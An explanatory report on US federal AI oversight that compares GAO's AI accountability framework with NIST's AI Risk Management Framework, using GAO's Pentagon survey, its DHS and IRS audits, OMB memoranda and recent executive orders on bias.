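GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI use. The examples included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results of the survey, which ran from June to August 2025:

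- All ten had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.
- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the tenets.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

These are officials' own answers about ten systems, in a department that had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. GAO cautioned that they cannot show how common the problems are. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when uncertainty about future monitoring is less worrying.

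The evidence about the department's central oversight is firmer. Its Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department said they had problems in that period that collaboration could have helped with. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing. The department agreed, but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

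These commitments were weak criteria, although an agency's own commitments can be strong ones. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they came from a memo and were not a department instruction. The department can also change its priorities. Its January 2026 strategy put speed first and called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The department could not have rewritten GAO's practices if the auditors had used those as criteria, although it could have rejected them.

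### Do these audits reward paperwork?

The DHS audit gives considerable support to the objection that such audits reward agencies for good records rather than good systems. GAO's grades depended on what CISA could document, so an agency with excellent software would have scored badly if it had lost its records. In four of its seven recommendations to CISA, GAO explicitly asked the agency to "document" something. GAO published no figure for how much personal information the software missed, which is what a person named in a threat report would most want to know.

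GAO's notes on closing its recommendations to CISA list new procedures, plans and metrics, but don't record whether CISA now makes fewer errors. The IRS finished describing its models before it finished working out how to validate them. Describing a model is usually easier than working out how to validate it, and it allows GAO to close more recommendations.

Testing, however, often depends on records. For example, nobody could have reliably repeated the IRS's selection without knowing how to divide the data. GAO also argued that documentation preserves knowledge when staff leave, and CISA had lost knowledge this way. Audits of documents can also lead to measurement, as when a recommendation about metrics led to CISA's dashboard of false detections and delays. The sex-based risk scores at the IRS were a problem with the system itself.

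The objection is strong against the DHS audit but weaker against the framework, which includes practices that call for running tests, though GAO did not select them for that audit. An audit that added practice 3.3 could have given the software reports containing known personal details and counted how many of those details it missed. This would have cost more and needed CISA's cooperation, but it seems feasible because CISA already tests the system with synthetic data.

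### Generative models and agents

The framework may also fit poorly with systems that agencies buy ready-made, especially generative models, which produce text or images, and agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The audits so far cannot settle this, because the DHS and IRS systems that GAO judged against the framework's practices all flag, score or select things, and none was a generative model or an agent.

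Agencies may struggle with the data practices. CISA could not document the development data for its own fairly small system. An agency that buys a large language model never had the training data, and the vendor may refuse to describe it. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force response to the Defense survey included a complaint that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. Agencies could learn from one another which contract terms help, but officials at four of them, including DHS and VA, told GAO they were not prepared to collect such lessons because their policies did not require it.

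The performance practices need adapting as well. An auditor can calculate precision and recall for software that flags fraud, because each case either is fraud or is not, but a long document has no single correct summary. GAO has faced this problem in its own work, and its strategy requires staff to review AI-generated content before using it in an audit, ground it in verifiable sources, and disclose it. The review and disclosure requirements resemble the framework's practices on human supervision and transparency. The requirement for verifiable sources is more specific than anything in the 31 practices, and an auditor could test for it by checking a sample of statements against their cited sources.

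Because GAO wrote its practices broadly, those on governance and monitoring should transfer more easily. An agency can name the person responsible for a chatbot, set a limit on acceptable errors and decide when to retire it, regardless of who built the model.

Agents are harder to audit because a reviewer who approves an agent's final answer may never see the steps that led to it. GAO plans to build agents for its own staff, but its strategy includes no controls specific to them. An auditor would need to know which tools and records an agent could reach, what it was allowed to do without approval, and what it did. Auditors would most naturally request that information under practice 4.3, on traceability, but the framework sets no standard for how complete the record should be.

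## How does it relate to NIST's framework and to binding rules?

GAO's framework shares its ground with a better-known guide, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST issued it in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, and it is voluntary. It has four functions:

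- Govern covers the policies, roles and culture an organisation needs to handle AI risk.
- Map covers the system's purpose and setting, and whom it might help or harm.
- Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks.
- Manage covers deciding which risks to deal with first, and how.

The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a result to aim for, such as having a way to keep an inventory of AI systems. NIST's companion Playbook gives an explanation, suggested actions and documentation questions for each one. NIST says readers can use as many or as few of these suggestions as suit them.

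### What NIST took from GAO

GAO's framework drew on earlier work by NIST. It listed NIST's 2019 plan for AI standards among existing federal guidance and used NIST's definition of sensitive information. Elham Tabassi of NIST took part in GAO's 2020 forum and later led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

In August 2021, eight weeks after GAO published its framework, GAO scientist Dennis Mayo e-mailed the address NIST had set up for its own framework. In *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework*, Mayo (2021) said GAO wanted to make sure NIST knew of its work and offered to answer questions, but he proposed no wording. The e-mail shows that NIST had GAO's framework while drafting its own, but it is not evidence that the two agencies wrote anything together.

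The Playbook is much stronger evidence of influence. NIST lists GAO's framework as a resource for 16 of the 19 subcategories in NIST's *Govern*, 16 of 18 in *Map*, 11 of 13 in *Manage* and at least 8 of 22 in *Measure*. That makes at least 51 of the 72. NIST also copied many of GAO's questions word for word:

| GAO key practice | What GAO asks | Where NIST repeats the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Roles and responsibilities | What authority staff have, and how far the organisation has made this clear | Govern 1.4, 2.1 and 2.3 |
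| 1.4 Workforce | How the organisation decides which skills it needs, checks that staff have them, and recruits people who reflect the community affected | Govern 2.2 |
| 1.6 Risk management | Whether the risk plan covers purchasing, cybersecurity and system failure, among other things | Govern 6.1 and 6.2 |
| 1.7 Specifications | Whether the organisation has defined technical requirements, and how they fit the system's goals | Map 2.1 and 3.3 |

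Some of the copying was careless. The question from practice 1.6 refers to "the plan", but NIST left out GAO's first question under that practice, which introduces the risk management plan. A question under Map 1.2 still ends with "according to forum participants", apparently a leftover from GAO's account of its forum.

The count of 51 is a rough measure of GAO's influence. It may overstate that influence, because NIST deliberately repeats material across categories so that readers need not move between them. It also omits some borrowing, such as under Govern 3.1, on diverse teams, where NIST reproduces several of GAO's sentences without listing GAO as a resource.

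NIST's Playbook uses GAO's questions as prompts for an organisation to document its own arrangements. It leaves out GAO's audit procedures, so it gives outsiders no steps for checking the answers.

### How the two differ

| | GAO's framework | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To hold organisations accountable for their AI | To help organisations manage the risks of AI |
| Users | Managers, auditors and other outside assessors | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI |
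| Unit of analysis | Usually one AI system and the organisation responsible for it | Risks in a particular setting, and the organisation's whole set of AI systems |
| Treatment of risk | One key practice (1.6), which also informs others | The organising idea |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews and tests that an auditor collects | Records that the organisation decides to keep |

NIST goes into more detail on risk. Its Playbook describes a common method of scoring a risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. Suppose an agency rates both from 1 to 5. A chatbot that often gives the wrong office hours might score 1 × 4 = 4, while a model that occasionally stops an eligible person's benefits might score 5 × 2 = 10. The agency would then put more effort into the benefits model, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

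Under the AI RMF, managers can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. If they accept some of it, NIST suggests that they record the remaining risk and tell the people who buy or use the system about it. GAO asks whether an organisation has defined its risk tolerance, but gives managers less help than NIST does in setting one.

The difference in evidence is clearest when an agency may need to switch a system off. Under Manage 2.4, NIST suggests that the agency set thresholds for deactivation, prepare a backup, keep material for any legal review, and investigate the cause afterwards. A manager could build a shutdown procedure from that list. GAO offers less help with designing one, but under practice 1.2 its auditor would ask the staff on duty whether they know who can stop the system.

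NIST is also more explicit about vendors. It has separate categories for third-party risks under three of its functions, while GAO deals with vendors mainly within practice 1.6. Under Map 4.2, NIST suggests that organisations treat a third party's obstruction of their risk assessments as a sign of higher risk. This helps an agency whose vendor will not describe its training data, because the agency can count the refusal against the product even if it never gets the information.

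### Matching the principles to the functions

NIST has published crosswalks, or tables of correspondence, between the AI RMF and several other documents, but neither agency appears to have published one for GAO's framework. The Playbook comes closest, although NIST does not give the numbers of the key practices it draws on. An approximate match looks like this:

| GAO principle | Closest NIST function | Where the match is loose |
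|---|---|---|
| Governance | Govern | Clear goals (1.1) also belong under Map, and risk management (1.6) runs through all four functions |
| Data | Map and Measure | NIST has no function for data |
| Performance | Measure | Human supervision (3.9) fits better under Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5 |
| Monitoring | Manage and Measure | Govern also covers periodic review and the retirement of systems |

The two frameworks match least closely on data. GAO gives data eight key practices, while NIST spreads the same concerns over several subcategories. Map 2.3 covers how an organisation selects and collects data, Measure 2.2 covers whether data from human subjects represent the relevant population, and Govern 4.2 includes a question about the data's origins. An agency that organised its records by NIST's functions might have everything a GAO auditor wanted about data, but in several files. CISA scored worst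 on data in GAO's 2024 audit, so an agency that uses the AI RMF would benefit from keeping those records together.

### Do they duplicate each other?

There is a good case for handling the GAO and NIST frameworks in a single programme. They cover most of the same topics and share many questions, so an agency that ran a separate programme for each would do much of the work twice.

The NIST and GAO frameworks overlap, so the usual distinction, that NIST's guides managers while GAO's equips auditors, is too simple. Mayo's e-mail describes GAO's framework as a tool for federal programme managers as well as outside auditors, and GAO says in the foreword that organisations need to understand how others will evaluate their AI. NIST's Playbook recommends separating the people who test a system from those who develop it, and suggests that organisations ask whether independent third parties can audit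 their systems.

The better argument that GAO's framework doesn't simply duplicate NIST's is that it includes audit procedures. NIST can tell an agency to use independent assessors, but an assessor with only the Playbook would have to work out what evidence to collect. GAO's procedures outline that evidence. Auditors would therefore lose more than managers if GAO's framework disappeared, because managers could find most of its advice in the AI RMF. A sensible agency would probably run one programme based on the AI RMF and use GAO's procedures to check whether its records would satisfy an outside assessor.

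NIST also added a profile for generative AI to its guidance in July 2024, while GAO's 31 practices have not changed since 2021.

### The rules that bind agencies

Unlike the two frameworks, executive orders, statutes and OMB's memoranda bind federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, in December 2020. Its nine principles require, among other things, that agencies' AI be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. The order exempts AI in defence and national security systems, AI built into common commercial products such as word processors, and AI research. GAO published its framework almost seven months after the order.

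The order also required agencies to keep an inventory of their AI use cases, and Congress wrote that requirement into law in December 2022. Agencies must change any listed use that conflicts with the order so that it complies, or retire it.

Many agencies were slow to comply. In December 2023 GAO reported on 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in their inventories for fiscal year 2022. About 200 of those uses were current. Five of the 20 agencies gave complete information, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements GAO checked. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and in 2024 it judged that the Department of Homeland Security's newer inventory still had gaps. Gaps and errors in an inventory matter for audits under the framework because auditors often start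 with the inventory, as GAO did at that department.

GAO found that OMB was also late and had not yet issued the guidance on buying and using AI that the law required. OMB issued it in two memoranda in 2024, under President Biden. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems. They must test a system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its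 chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

Several of these duties overlap with GAO's key practices. OMB requires agencies that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data to test in other ways, such as querying the system and observing its outputs. Participants in GAO's forum recommended similar input-output testing. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. This reviewer is more independent than the developers, but less so than GAO or an inspector general.

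Neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 requires agencies to use GAO's framework. Both apply only to federal agencies, so they would not cover the state agency in the earlier fraud example, though a state auditor could still use GAO's framework there.

### How voluntary practices gain force

Agencies do not have to follow GAO's practices, but an auditor can use them as criteria and report where an agency falls short. The agency's head must then respond in writing to any recommendations. CISA, for example, wrote its monitoring plan after GAO's 2024 audit.

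The practices have more force when a binding rule backs them. For example, OMB's memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deploying them, so an agency would find it hard to dispute that it had to test. GAO's procedures under practice 3.7 then help the auditor find out what testing took place and whether it was adequate. Practice 1.8, on compliance, has the auditor check the system directly against laws, regulations and federal guidance. The auditor would also need to look for a waiver, since an agency with a valid one has not broken the rule.

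Binding rules can change when a new administration takes office. GAO had recommended that OMB publish a plan for its AI guidance, and closed the recommendation in July 2024 because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained one. President Trump revoked that order six months later. GAO's practices did not change over the same period, so auditors can assess a system against the same standard from one administration to the next.

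### Bias and equity

Federal policy has moved furthest from the framework on bias. Practices 2.7 and 3.8 have organisations look for "potential biases, inequities, and other societal concerns" in a system's data and then in its results. OMB's 2024 memorandum on using AI similarly required agencies using AI that affected people's rights to assess its impact on equity and fairness, and to reduce any algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement, M-25-21, dropped this as a separate requirement, though agencies must still assess effects on civil rights.

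The President also made changes. In April 2025, he directed agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, which NIST defines broadly as a neutral-seeming policy or practice that disproportionately harms a group with a protected trait. In July, Executive Order 14319 required the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of distortion. That December, OMB explained in memorandum M-26-04 how agencies should put these requirements into their contracts.

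"Bias" now has two meanings in federal AI policy. In Executive Order 14319 it means political slant in what a language model writes, while in GAO's practice 3.8 it includes a system working worse for some groups than for others. A model that avoids partisan opinions could satisfy the order but still be biased under practice 3.8, for example if it summarises benefit claims less accurately when applicants write in non-standard English.

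These orders do not bind GAO, which works for Congress, and they cannot repeal anti-discrimination statutes. But they may make practices 2.7 and 3.8 harder to apply. If an agency has deleted its equity goals, auditors have fewer criteria to use, and the agency may stop collecting the data on race or sex that auditors need to compare groups.

An auditor could sometimes make the same finding on grounds of waste. In the earlier fraud example, about five in six of the group B claimants the model flagged were honest, so most investigations of that group would find no fraud. Even an agency that cared only about cost would want to know this. But the argument would not work for every disparity, because some errors harm people without costing the agency much.

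NIST warns that some methods of correcting bias use demographic information in ways that could conflict with the ban on intentional discrimination. An auditor can recommend measuring error rates by group without recommending a separate threshold for each group.

The AI RMF is about to change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is still revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterward. It may cut some of the text it borrowed from GAO, and an obvious candidate is the question about recruiting staff who reflect the affected community, which it copied from practice 1.4.
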